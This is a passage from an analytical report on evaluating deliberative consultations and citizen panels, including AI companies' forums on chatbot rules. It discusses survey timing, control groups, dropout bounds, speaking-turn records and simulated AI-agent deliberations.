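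The 220 per cent rise compares answers to two different questions. At the start, participants rated how confident they had been in the past that community input would influence the council's decisions, and 20 per cent chose one of the top two points on a five-point scale. At the end, they rated how confident they were that their own panel's recommendations would be implemented, and 64 per cent chose one of the top two points.

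MosaicLab had also asked the closing question at the start, when 42 per cent were confident. Confidence on that question therefore rose by 22 percentage points, half of the 44 points behind the headline. The other 22 points were there from the start, because people were already more hopeful about this panel than about consultations in general. The firm publishes the wording of all its questions and the growth on the matching ones, 52 per cent, so readers can check the headline figure. However, the summary misprints the closing result beside the 52 per cent figure as 86 per cent instead of 64.

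The number of responses also fell, from 314 at the start to 207 at the end. The share of confident respondents rose from 42 to 64 per cent, but their number stayed at about 132. In the extreme case, if the 107 missing people had all been doubtful from the start, the panels need not have changed anyone's mind. MosaicLab attributes the fall in responses to illness, work, bereavement and disruption during the pandemic. Those are plausible causes, but people who have lost faith in a panel also have less reason to fill in its last questionnaire. At Surf Coast Shire, 31 people answered the first survey and 10 answered the last. Comparing only people who answered both surveys would have removed most of this doubt.

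The result on trust is more reliable. The share who considered their council trustworthy and accountable rose from 46 per cent (roughly 144 people) to 82 per cent (roughly 170). Even if everyone missing at the end distrusted the council, those 170 would be 54 per cent of the original 314, which is still above the starting figure. But without a control group, nobody can tell how much trust in these councils changed among residents who took no part.

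Another finding, of 377 per cent growth in civic involvement, comes from comparing how involved participants were at the start with how involved they expected to be in future. People leaving a panel they enjoyed may intend to go to more meetings, but the survey didn't measure whether they went.

MosaicLab's *Does deliberative democracy make a difference?* (2022) extends the research to 23 processes, but its most striking figure for influence again compares answers to two different questions. On that comparison, confidence rose from 19 to 61 per cent. On the matching question, it rose from 41 to 61 per cent. MosaicLab says one purpose of the research is to support advocacy for this kind of engagement. It also sells and runs the processes it assesses, so it gains from high scores. An independent evaluator with the same answers would probably have led with the 20-point rise and explained who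 had stopped answering.

All these final surveys took place before the councils could have carried out the recommendations. To know whether the 64 per cent were right to be confident, researchers would have to find out what the councils did and whether the panellists noticed.

### Asking again after the sponsor replies

Researchers seldom follow up with participants. Jacquet and van der Does (2020), in *The Consequences of Deliberative Minipublics*, examined 212 publications on the effects of such forums and found that most looked at immediate ones. One reason is that it is easier to hand out a questionnaire at the end of an event than to trace people later.

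The evaluators of Climate Assembly UK, a citizens' assembly on cutting greenhouse gas emissions, surveyed its members again after two years. Involve, a British charity that promotes public participation, reports that 91 per cent of those who replied had made at least one change to their behaviour since taking part, and 49 per cent had made ten or more. Members who had changed nothing may have been less likely to reply, and there was no comparison group to show how many would have changed anyway. The figures cover members' own habits, not whether they were still satisfied with the assembly, or trusted the government more or less, after seeing what it did with their recommendations.

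None of the published ratings from Meta's forums, the 2023 dialogues or the moral graph study were collected after a company had responded. Of the evaluators of consultations on AI, Liverpool's came closest to asking participants again after the decision, by surveying them after the debriefing. But the organisations that might sign the charter had not yet shown whether they would keep to it.

An organiser who wants to know how participants react to the sponsor's decision could use the following schedule, with the same wording each time and the same people in both groups.

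| When | Questions for participants | Questions for the control group | What the answers add |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the briefing materials go out | Both kinds of efficacy; trust in the sponsor; expected influence on it | Efficacy and trust | The starting point |
| At the close | The same, plus satisfaction, fairness and the other ratings of the event | Efficacy and trust | The effect of taking part, before anyone knows the decision |
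| Two to four weeks after the sponsor replies | The same, plus what the sponsor decided, whether it gave reasons, and how acceptable the decision is | Efficacy, trust and how acceptable the decision is | The effect of the reply |
| Six months after the reply | Efficacy and trust; whether they have noticed any change in the chatbot; whether they would take part again | Efficacy, trust and whether they have noticed any change | Whether the gains or disappointments last |

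The survey after the reply should give participants and the control group the same neutral summary of the decision, because some participants won't have read it. Suppose a company rejects a forum's main proposal, and trust in the company falls from 5.5 to 4.2 among participants and from 4.8 to 4.4 among the control group. Trust fell by 1.3 points among participants and 0.4 in the control group, so taking part made the reaction 0.9 points worse. This difference would directly measure the frustration effect, which a survey on the last day of the forum cannot detect.

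Average satisfaction may hardly change even when many people are upset. In another invented case, 300 participants rate their satisfaction with the process at the close and again after the company's reply. The average at the close is 6.5. The company then adopts the rule that 180 of them wanted, and the average among those 180 rises to 7.5, while the average among the other 120 falls to 4. The overall average drops by only 0.4, to 6.1. The evaluator should therefore report the change separately for people who got what they wanted and people who didn't, grouping them by the preferences they gave before the company decided.

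People will drop out between surveys, so the evaluator should pay participants for each survey and compare only the answers of those who completed both. It also helps to report how the people who dropped out rated the event at its close, in case the later results come only from the more satisfied participants.

The third survey needs a fixed latest date, such as three months after the forum. Otherwise, the sponsor could avoid the most awkward survey by never replying. If the sponsor has not replied by then, the evaluator can replace the questions about the decision with one asking participants what they think has happened to their recommendations.

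## Checking ratings against records and against people the survey missed

A second survey after the sponsor's reply still collects participants' own accounts, and some participants won't answer it. An evaluator can check those accounts against records of the event, such as how often each person spoke or how the result changed during the discussion. Records don't help with people who left early, ignored the questionnaire or never came, so the evaluator has to work out how far their answers could have moved the ratings.

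### Speaking turns in three Italian juries

A citizens' jury is a small group of residents who question experts about an issue and then make recommendations. Mannarini and Fedi (2018), in *Using Quali-Quantitative Indicators for Assessing the Quality of Citizen Participation*, studied three juries in Italy with a total of 114 randomly selected members. Two met in Turin for two days each to discuss devolution, the transfer of powers from the national government to the regions. The third met for six days in the small Tuscan town of Castelfranco to discuss a proposed plant that would turn biomass into gas.

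The researchers filmed 20 sessions and transcribed 2,133 speaking turns, about a third of them by facilitators. Jurors spoke 5.9 times per session on average, but some spoke only once. In interviews a few days later, several jurors said that others had dominated the discussion because of their personality or knowledge of the subject. They still described the juries as democratic and felt free to give their opinions.

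Jurors also reported the imbalance on the questionnaire. They rated three statements, including "Some jurors dominated the discussion", from 1 (totally disagree) to 5 (totally agree). The average was about 3 in both Turin juries and 3.6 in Castelfranco. The jurors who called the process fair were therefore aware of the imbalance, and were probably judging whether they could speak when they wanted to. That is a reasonable standard, since someone with one good point may need only one turn, and someone whose experience nobody else shares may need longer than the others.

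The evidence that jurors thought the process was fair is more limited than the evidence on who spoke, because it comes only from the 27 jurors (about a quarter) who agreed to an interview. Jurors who resented having hardly spoken had less reason to volunteer. Mannarini and Fedi compare the juries with one another, but not quiet jurors with talkative ones.

An evaluator with recordings can make that comparison by matching each person's speaking time to their ratings. Suppose two members of a group of eight speak for 24 of the 40 minutes and rate the discussion 10 for fairness, while the other six rate it 6. The average of 7 looks acceptable, but three quarters of the group gave a 6. Online platforms that manage the queue of speakers could collect speaking times automatically.

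The researchers also coded each turn in the transcripts for whether it introduced a new argument or a new way of seeing the issue, and almost none did. Jurors were poorly placed to notice this. They told the interviewers that they had learned a lot, mostly from the experts. Psychologists who study small groups have found that members sometimes keep relevant information to themselves and discuss what everyone already knows. People who never hear a fact cannot lower their rating of the discussion for leaving it out. Participants are therefore better judges of whether others treated them with respect than of whether the group considered everything it should have.

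Jurors' ratings couldn't explain the outcome in Castelfranco either. Fewer than half of the jurors opposed the plant beforehand and 38 per cent had no definite opinion, but by the end almost all of them opposed it. Jurors who were interviewed attributed the change to the experts. On a ten-statement questionnaire about pressure to conform, scored from 10 to 50, the Castelfranco jury averaged 19.8 and the Turin juries about 16, a difference that was not statistically significant (p = 0.069). Most jurors evidently felt little pressure, but people who have adopted the majority's view may not remember being pressured.

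One Castelfranco juror was glad that "the people were asked directly about these issues", but the local authorities had set up the jury only after making a set of decisions.

### Why answers to the same survey agree with one another

In the Citizens' Initiative Review, 20 to 24 people spend four or five days studying a ballot measure, a proposed law put to a public vote. They question supporters, opponents and independent experts, then write a statement for other voters with the most important facts and the arguments on each side. Oregon prints the statement in the official pamphlet it posts to every voter. Organisers have also run unofficial pilots elsewhere, without a reliable way of getting the statement to voters.

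Researchers surveyed the panellists at fifteen reviews between 2010 and 2018, on subjects from marijuana to rent control, with 318 respondents and a response rate above 98 per cent. At the end of each day, panellists answered questions about respect, understanding and the opportunity to speak. At the end of the review, they rated how well it had weighed the arguments, evidence and values on each side and how satisfied they were, and said whether they had learned enough to make an informed decision. The researchers also measured how much each panellist's opinion of the ballot measure had changed. They then estimated how much each outcome differed between panellists whose ratings of the process were one point apart.

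| A rating one point higher (1–5) for | Satisfaction | Having learned enough | Change of opinion |
|---|---|---|---|
| How well the review weighed the arguments | +0.48 | +0.31 | −0.04 |
| The quality of the discussion | +0.53 | +0.45 | +0.21 |
| Share of the variation explained | 38% | 23% | 1% |

The last row also adjusts for each panellist's party and gender. Satisfaction and the sense of having learned enough clearly increased with both ratings of the process. Neither figure for change of opinion was statistically distinguishable from zero.

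The obvious reading is that good deliberation leaves people satisfied and well informed, and that may be right. But the same people supplied the ratings of the process and of the outcome, and that alone can make the two rise and fall together. Like the habit of agreeing that raises Cronbach's alpha, a tendency to give high or low marks adds the same amount to both answers. If a panellist's real opinion of the process has nothing to do with their real satisfaction, and the two are equally varied, the correlation between the answers is:

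correlation = variance of the tendency / (variance of the real opinions + variance of the tendency)

If a person's two real opinions are unrelated and each has a variance of 1, and the tendency to mark generously has a variance of 0.5, the correlation between the two ratings is 0.5/1.5, or 0.33. If the tendency varies as much as the opinions do, the correlation is 0.5.

The researchers calculated change of opinion by subtracting one answer from another, which cancels out a tendency to mark generously. This could be why the link with the process ratings nearly disappears, but another possible reason is that a rigorous review can confirm what someone already believed. The measure was also rough, because panellists reported their earlier opinion only after the review in every year except 2014. The researchers found more change in 2014, when they asked beforehand, because people looking back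 were more likely to say that they had been undecided.

The timing of the surveys is some evidence that generous marking isn't the whole explanation. Panellists rated the discussion each day, but rated the arguments only at the end, together with their satisfaction. If their mood on the last day had produced the links with satisfaction, the link should have been weaker for the discussion ratings than for the argument ratings, but it was about as strong. The daily surveys don't settle the matter, though, because a person who marks generously one day probably does so on other days too.

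An evaluator can remove the problem by collecting the two measures from different people. In a forum with 60 small groups, a random half of each group could rate the discussion and the other half could rate their satisfaction. If groups with better-rated discussions also have more satisfied members, one person's marking habits can't explain the link. An evaluator can also replace one rating with a record, such as the results of Meta's quiz. The Brazilian participants rated Meta's forum highest but learned least.

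Panellists in Oregon's official reviews knew that their statement would reach every voter, but they were no more satisfied than panellists in the pilots, which had no official standing, and they rated the process no higher. They did change their opinions more, by an average of 1.35 points on a five-point scale compared with 1.09. Similarly, panellists changed their opinions more in five-day reviews than in four-day ones (1.42 points against 1.12) but were not significantly more satisfied. These are loose comparisons, since every official review took place in Oregon and the five-day reviews were the first four ever held. Still, an evaluator who looked only at satisfaction would have concluded that neither official standing nor the extra day made any difference.

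### Measuring influence instead of asking about it

Participants' belief that they had influence is easier to check when the group's result is a set of numbers. On the similarity score that Anthis and colleagues use, where 100 is an exact match, someone who wanted to split a budget 40, 30, 20 and 10 per cent across four priorities and got 25 per cent for each scores 80. To find out whether that person influenced the budget, an evaluator needs to know what the group would have chosen without them. If it would have chosen 20, 25, 25 and 30 per cent, the score would have been 75, so the person's presence moved the budget 5 points closer to what they wanted.

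The table adds two more invented people, each in a different group.

| | Wanted | Group's budget without them | Group's final budget | Similarity | Shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | 40/30/20/10 | 20/25/25/30 | 25/25/25/25 | 80 | +5 |
| Ben | 25/25/25/25 | 25/25/25/25 | 25/25/25/25 | 100 | 0 |
| Chloe | 70/10/10/10 | 25/25/25/25 | 40/20/20/20 | 70 | +15 |

Ben got exactly the budget he wanted but had no effect on the outcome, while Chloe moved her group the most but ended up furthest from her preference. If their ratings of their own influence follow how pleased they are with the budget, Ben will give the highest rating and Chloe the lowest, which is the reverse of their actual influence. A shift can also be negative, if someone argues so badly that the group moves away from their position.

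Anthis and colleagues measured the average shift in 6,000 simulated discussions. In each one, five AI agents represented invented people from a pool of 368. The final budget had an average similarity of 74.99 to the wishes of the people whose agents took part, compared with 68.77 for the budgets of other groups on the same topic, where those people had no agent. Having an agent in the discussion therefore raised the average similarity by about 6.2 points.

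That is close to what equal influence would produce. Without an agent, the average gap between a person's wishes and the budget was about 31 points. If the budget were simply the average of five people's wishes, taking part would close a fifth of the gap, or 6.2 points. The match is partly luck, since the agents settled the budget by arguing and the comparison groups had different members. But the same calculation can help judge ratings. If a forum's result averages the wishes of 500 people, taking part closes only one five-hundredth of the gap, about 0.06 points. Participants in such a forum who rate their own influence at 8 out of 10 are almost certainly wrong, unless they mean the influence of all 500 together. The questionnaire should ask about "you" and "the participants as a whole" separately.

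The simulation also shows that people can gain influence for reasons they would not notice. An agent that spoke fifth and last in each round brought the budget about 1.8 points closer to its person's wishes than one that spoke first. An agent that stated its person's preferred percentages gained about 2.5 points over one that gave no numbers, and exaggerating the percentages did no better. Ten extra words per message added about 0.4 points. In the main experiment, which used models from five developers, agents built on Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 had the most influence.

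In the experiment with human participants, people rated their influence over the outcome, but Anthis and colleagues report no comparison between those ratings and the budgets. Their data would support part of this comparison, because participants divided the budget themselves before each process. The researchers would still need the budget that each group would have chosen without the participant. Since every other member was an AI agent, they could estimate this budget by rerunning the discussion with an agent in the participant's place or with nobody there. They would need to average many runs, because the agents' responses would vary between them.

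One reason to check ratings against records is that the AI system that wrote the budget had instructions to make "real changes" with each new draft, usually moving at least one priority by ten points or more unless the group clearly favoured the existing version. People in the direct discussion sent a message and then saw a different budget. Many could have concluded that they had changed it, although the system would probably have changed something whatever they wrote.

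A similar comparison works when the result is a written text. In another 1,000 simulated discussions, agents drafted rules for swarms of AI agents, and the invented people then rated from 1 to 5 how well the policies represented them. On average, they gave their own group's policy 4.65 and the policy of a group they had no part in 3.97. The rule a person most wanted appeared in 90 per cent of their own groups' policies and 69 per cent of the other groups' policies. This overlap is partly because 916 of the 1,000 policies required a human to approve certain actions, so anybody who wanted such a rule would find it in almost any policy.

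An AI model played these people, and such models may be easier to please than humans. But organisers could borrow the method by asking each participant to judge both their own group's result and another group's. If people rate their own group's result at 8 and another group's at 7.5, most of the 8 does not come from having taken part. This comparison measures influence on the group. To measure influence on the sponsor, the evaluator still needs the sponsor's dated plans from before the consultation.

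### People who left or didn't answer

A process can look better than it was if participants drop out or skip the final questionnaire. An evaluator can calculate the largest error this could have caused without knowing anything about the missing people.

Suppose 1,000 people start a consultation, 700 answer the survey, and 609 of the 700 are satisfied. The organiser reports 87 per cent. If all 300 missing people were dissatisfied, the true share is 609 out of 1,000, or 60.9 per cent. If all of them were satisfied, it is 909 out of 1,000, or 90.9 per cent. In general:

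lowest possible share = share who answered × share of those who are satisfied

highest possible share = lowest possible share + share who didn't answer

The range is always as wide as the share of people who are missing, here 30 points. Weighting the answers or asking the 700 more questions cannot narrow it without an assumption about the 300. The reported figure is near the top of the range because most of those who answered were satisfied. The missing people could lower it by up to 26 points but raise it by at most 4.

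The same calculation applies to the 2023 dialogues on AI assistants, where about 90 per cent of the people recruited completed their session.

| Rating | Reported share | Share who answered | Lowest possible | Highest possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented consultation, satisfied | 87% | 70% | 60.9% | 90.9% |
| Dialogues, first round: trust in the process | 69% | about 90% | 62.1% | 72.1% |
| Dialogues, third round: trust in the process | 82% | about 90% | 73.8% | 83.8% |
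| Dialogues, first round: enjoyable or meaningful | 85% | about 90% | 76.5% | 86.5% |
| Dialogues, third round: enjoyable or meaningful | 89% | about 90% | 80.1% | 90.1% |

If about 90 per cent of participants completed each round, the lowest possible trust figure for the third round is higher than the highest possible figure for the first, so dropouts can't explain the rise in trust in the process. The ranges for enjoyment overlap, so dropouts alone could account for the small rise from 85 to 89 per cent.

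The calculation is only possible if organisers publish how many people started, which Anthis and colleagues, for example, don't do. Judging by the statistics from the Italian juries, the comparison of how much jurors felt others had dominated covers 71 of the 114 jurors, although all of them received the questionnaire. Any percentage based on those 71 could be off by up to 38 points, and the jurors most annoyed by others dominating may well be among the missing.

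Worst-case ranges are pessimistic, since it would be odd if all 300 missing people felt the same way. Evaluators can narrow the ranges by following up with some of those people. If the organiser picks 60 of the 300 at random and gets answers from all 60 by phone, and 30 say they were satisfied, the best estimate is that 150 of the 300 were satisfied. That makes 759 out of 1,000, or about 76 per cent. Allowing for chance in the choice of the 60, the true figure probably lies between 72 and 80 per cent, a range of about 8 points instead of 30. If only 40 of the 60 answer, the evaluator has to apply the worst-case calculation to the other 20, and the range widens again.

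Asking people why they are leaving as they go is cheaper than contacting them later. An online platform can show a single question to anyone who closes the session. Answers such as "I have to collect my daughter" and "nobody was listening to me" lead to very different conclusions about the dropouts.

People also skip individual questions, and an evaluator can handle a skipped question in the same way as a skipped survey. "I can't tell" is different because it is an answer. If 40 per cent of participants can't tell whether they influenced the company, that is a finding about the consultation, and leaving them out of the percentages would hide it.

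### People who stay away

Worst-case ranges become useless when nearly everyone is missing from the data. If a company invites 20,000 users and 1,000 take part, of whom 870 are satisfied, the share of the 20,000 who would have been satisfied could be anything from about 4 to 99 per cent. Evaluators need other evidence about the people who stayed away, beginning with why they did not take part.

In AI consultations, the use of AI to run the event may be part of the answer. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in deliberation*, tested this on 1,850 German adults from an online panel matched to the population by age, gender, region and education. Each person read about six tasks involved in running an online deliberation, such as summarising contributions, checking facts or flagging disruptive behaviour, chosen at random from a list of twelve. The researchers also chose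 at random which three tasks human moderators would do and which three AI tools would do, and otherwise kept the wording almost the same.

After each description, people rated on a seven-point scale how interested they would be in taking part. They also rated five statements about quality, including whether the process would ensure a fair discussion and whether they trusted it. When humans did the task, 47.4 per cent rated their interest above the middle of the scale, compared with 40.0 per cent when AI did it. For expected quality, the share fell from 56.9 per cent with humans to 47.5 per cent with AI.

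Willingness fell by an average of 0.3 points on the seven-point scale. It fell by nearly 0.6 points among people two points above average in how risky they thought AI was, and hardly at all among people two points below average. How people felt about technology in general made no difference, and neither income nor education predicted how willing they were to take part. Among the 761 people who said at least once that they had no interest in taking part with AI, 45 per cent gave distrust or fear of AI as a reason and 13 per cent said that they preferred dealing with humans. The researchers used an AI model to sort these written answers into categories.

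The respondents only read descriptions, and saying that a session sounds interesting is much easier than giving up a weekend to attend one. The result may also differ outside Germany. But people who receive an invitation usually know no more than these respondents did, so their first reaction matters even if they would have enjoyed attending.

This helps to reconcile the experiment with research in which AI does well. In a 2024 study, Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues found that participants often preferred group statements written by an AI system to those written by human mediators. Those participants were already taking part, whereas Jungherr and Rauchfleisch studied the earlier decision about whether to take part, when the people least likely to approve can decline.

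When people who would give low ratings stay away, the average rating can rise while the process gets worse. Suppose a company can invite 200 AI sceptics and 200 enthusiasts to a forum. The enthusiasts would rate it 8 whoever moderates. The sceptics would rate it 7 with a human moderator and 6 with an AI one. With a human moderator everyone comes, and the average is 7.5. With an AI moderator only 50 of the sceptics come, and the average is 7.6. The company would conclude that people slightly prefer the AI moderator, although nobody does. Had everyone come, the average would have been 7.0. This drop in attendance is far steeper than any in the German results, but smaller drops bias the average in the same direction.

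The experiments on moderation described earlier can't detect this, because they compare human and AI moderators only among people who have already agreed to attend. The company could test for it by randomising the invitations, telling half of the people invited that a person will moderate and the other half that an AI system will. The evaluator would then compare how many in each group accept and what each group thinks of AI. Organisers have to send invitations anyway, so the test adds almost no expense, provided each group gets the moderator it was promised.

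The organisers can also ask people who decline to take part one or two questions, such as what they think of AI and of the company. If 30 per cent of those who accept distrust the company, compared with 55 per cent of those who decline, the satisfaction ratings come from a group friendlier to the company than its users as a whole. The evaluator could weight the answers by trust in the company as well as by age and education, but this assumes that the distrustful people who took part resemble those who declined.

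### What outsiders make of a consultation

Most people affected by a chatbot's rules will never be invited to a consultation about them. Coglianese criticised satisfaction surveys partly for leaving these people out, and the remedy is to ask them. Participants' ratings can't show that a consultation made the sponsor's decision more acceptable to the public, as sponsors often want to claim, because participants have had a weekend of briefings and discussion that the public has not.

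A survey experiment can directly test how learning about a consultation affects whether people who weren't involved accept the resulting decision. Suppose a company holds a forum with 500 users and then decides to let its chatbot remember earlier conversations. An evaluator recruits 1,200 people who did not take part, asks whether they favour the idea, and randomly assigns them to three groups of 400. The first group reads only that the company made the decision. The second also reads that 500 users discussed the rule and most supported it. The third reads all of this, and also that the forum was advisory and the company had drafted the rule beforehand. Everyone then rates how acceptable the decision is, from 0 to 10.

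In invented results, the averages might be 5.0, 5.8 and 5.1. If the standard deviation is 2.5, the margin of error on each difference is about 0.35. In this example, the forum makes the decision more acceptable to outsiders, but nearly all of the gain disappears when they learn how little the forum decided. A company that publicised the 5.8 would be relying on the public not knowing how little influence the forum had.

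Evaluators should first ask people for their own view of the rule. In the survey experiments on influence and outcomes described earlier, people found decisions much more acceptable when they got the outcome they wanted. A rule that 70 per cent of the public already likes will therefore get high ratings however the company's process is described. Evaluators learn more from the other 30 per cent, by checking whether the forum makes them more willing to accept a decision they dislike. With 400 people per group, each group would include about 120 opponents, enough for an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of about 0.9 points but not one of 0.3.

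Outsiders also need a chance to judge the participants' reasons. The Citizens' Initiative Review provides this by having its panellists write a statement for voters who weren't in the room. An AI company could have its participants write a one-page statement of their reasons and show it to a random half of the outsiders. If reading it changes nobody's view of the rule, the participants' satisfaction with their discussion doesn't indicate how others will see that discussion.

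The sample should include people who don't use the product but are affected by the rule. For the memory feature, these are the friends and relatives whom users describe to the chatbot. They might object to a company storing what others say about them, and a survey of users would miss them.
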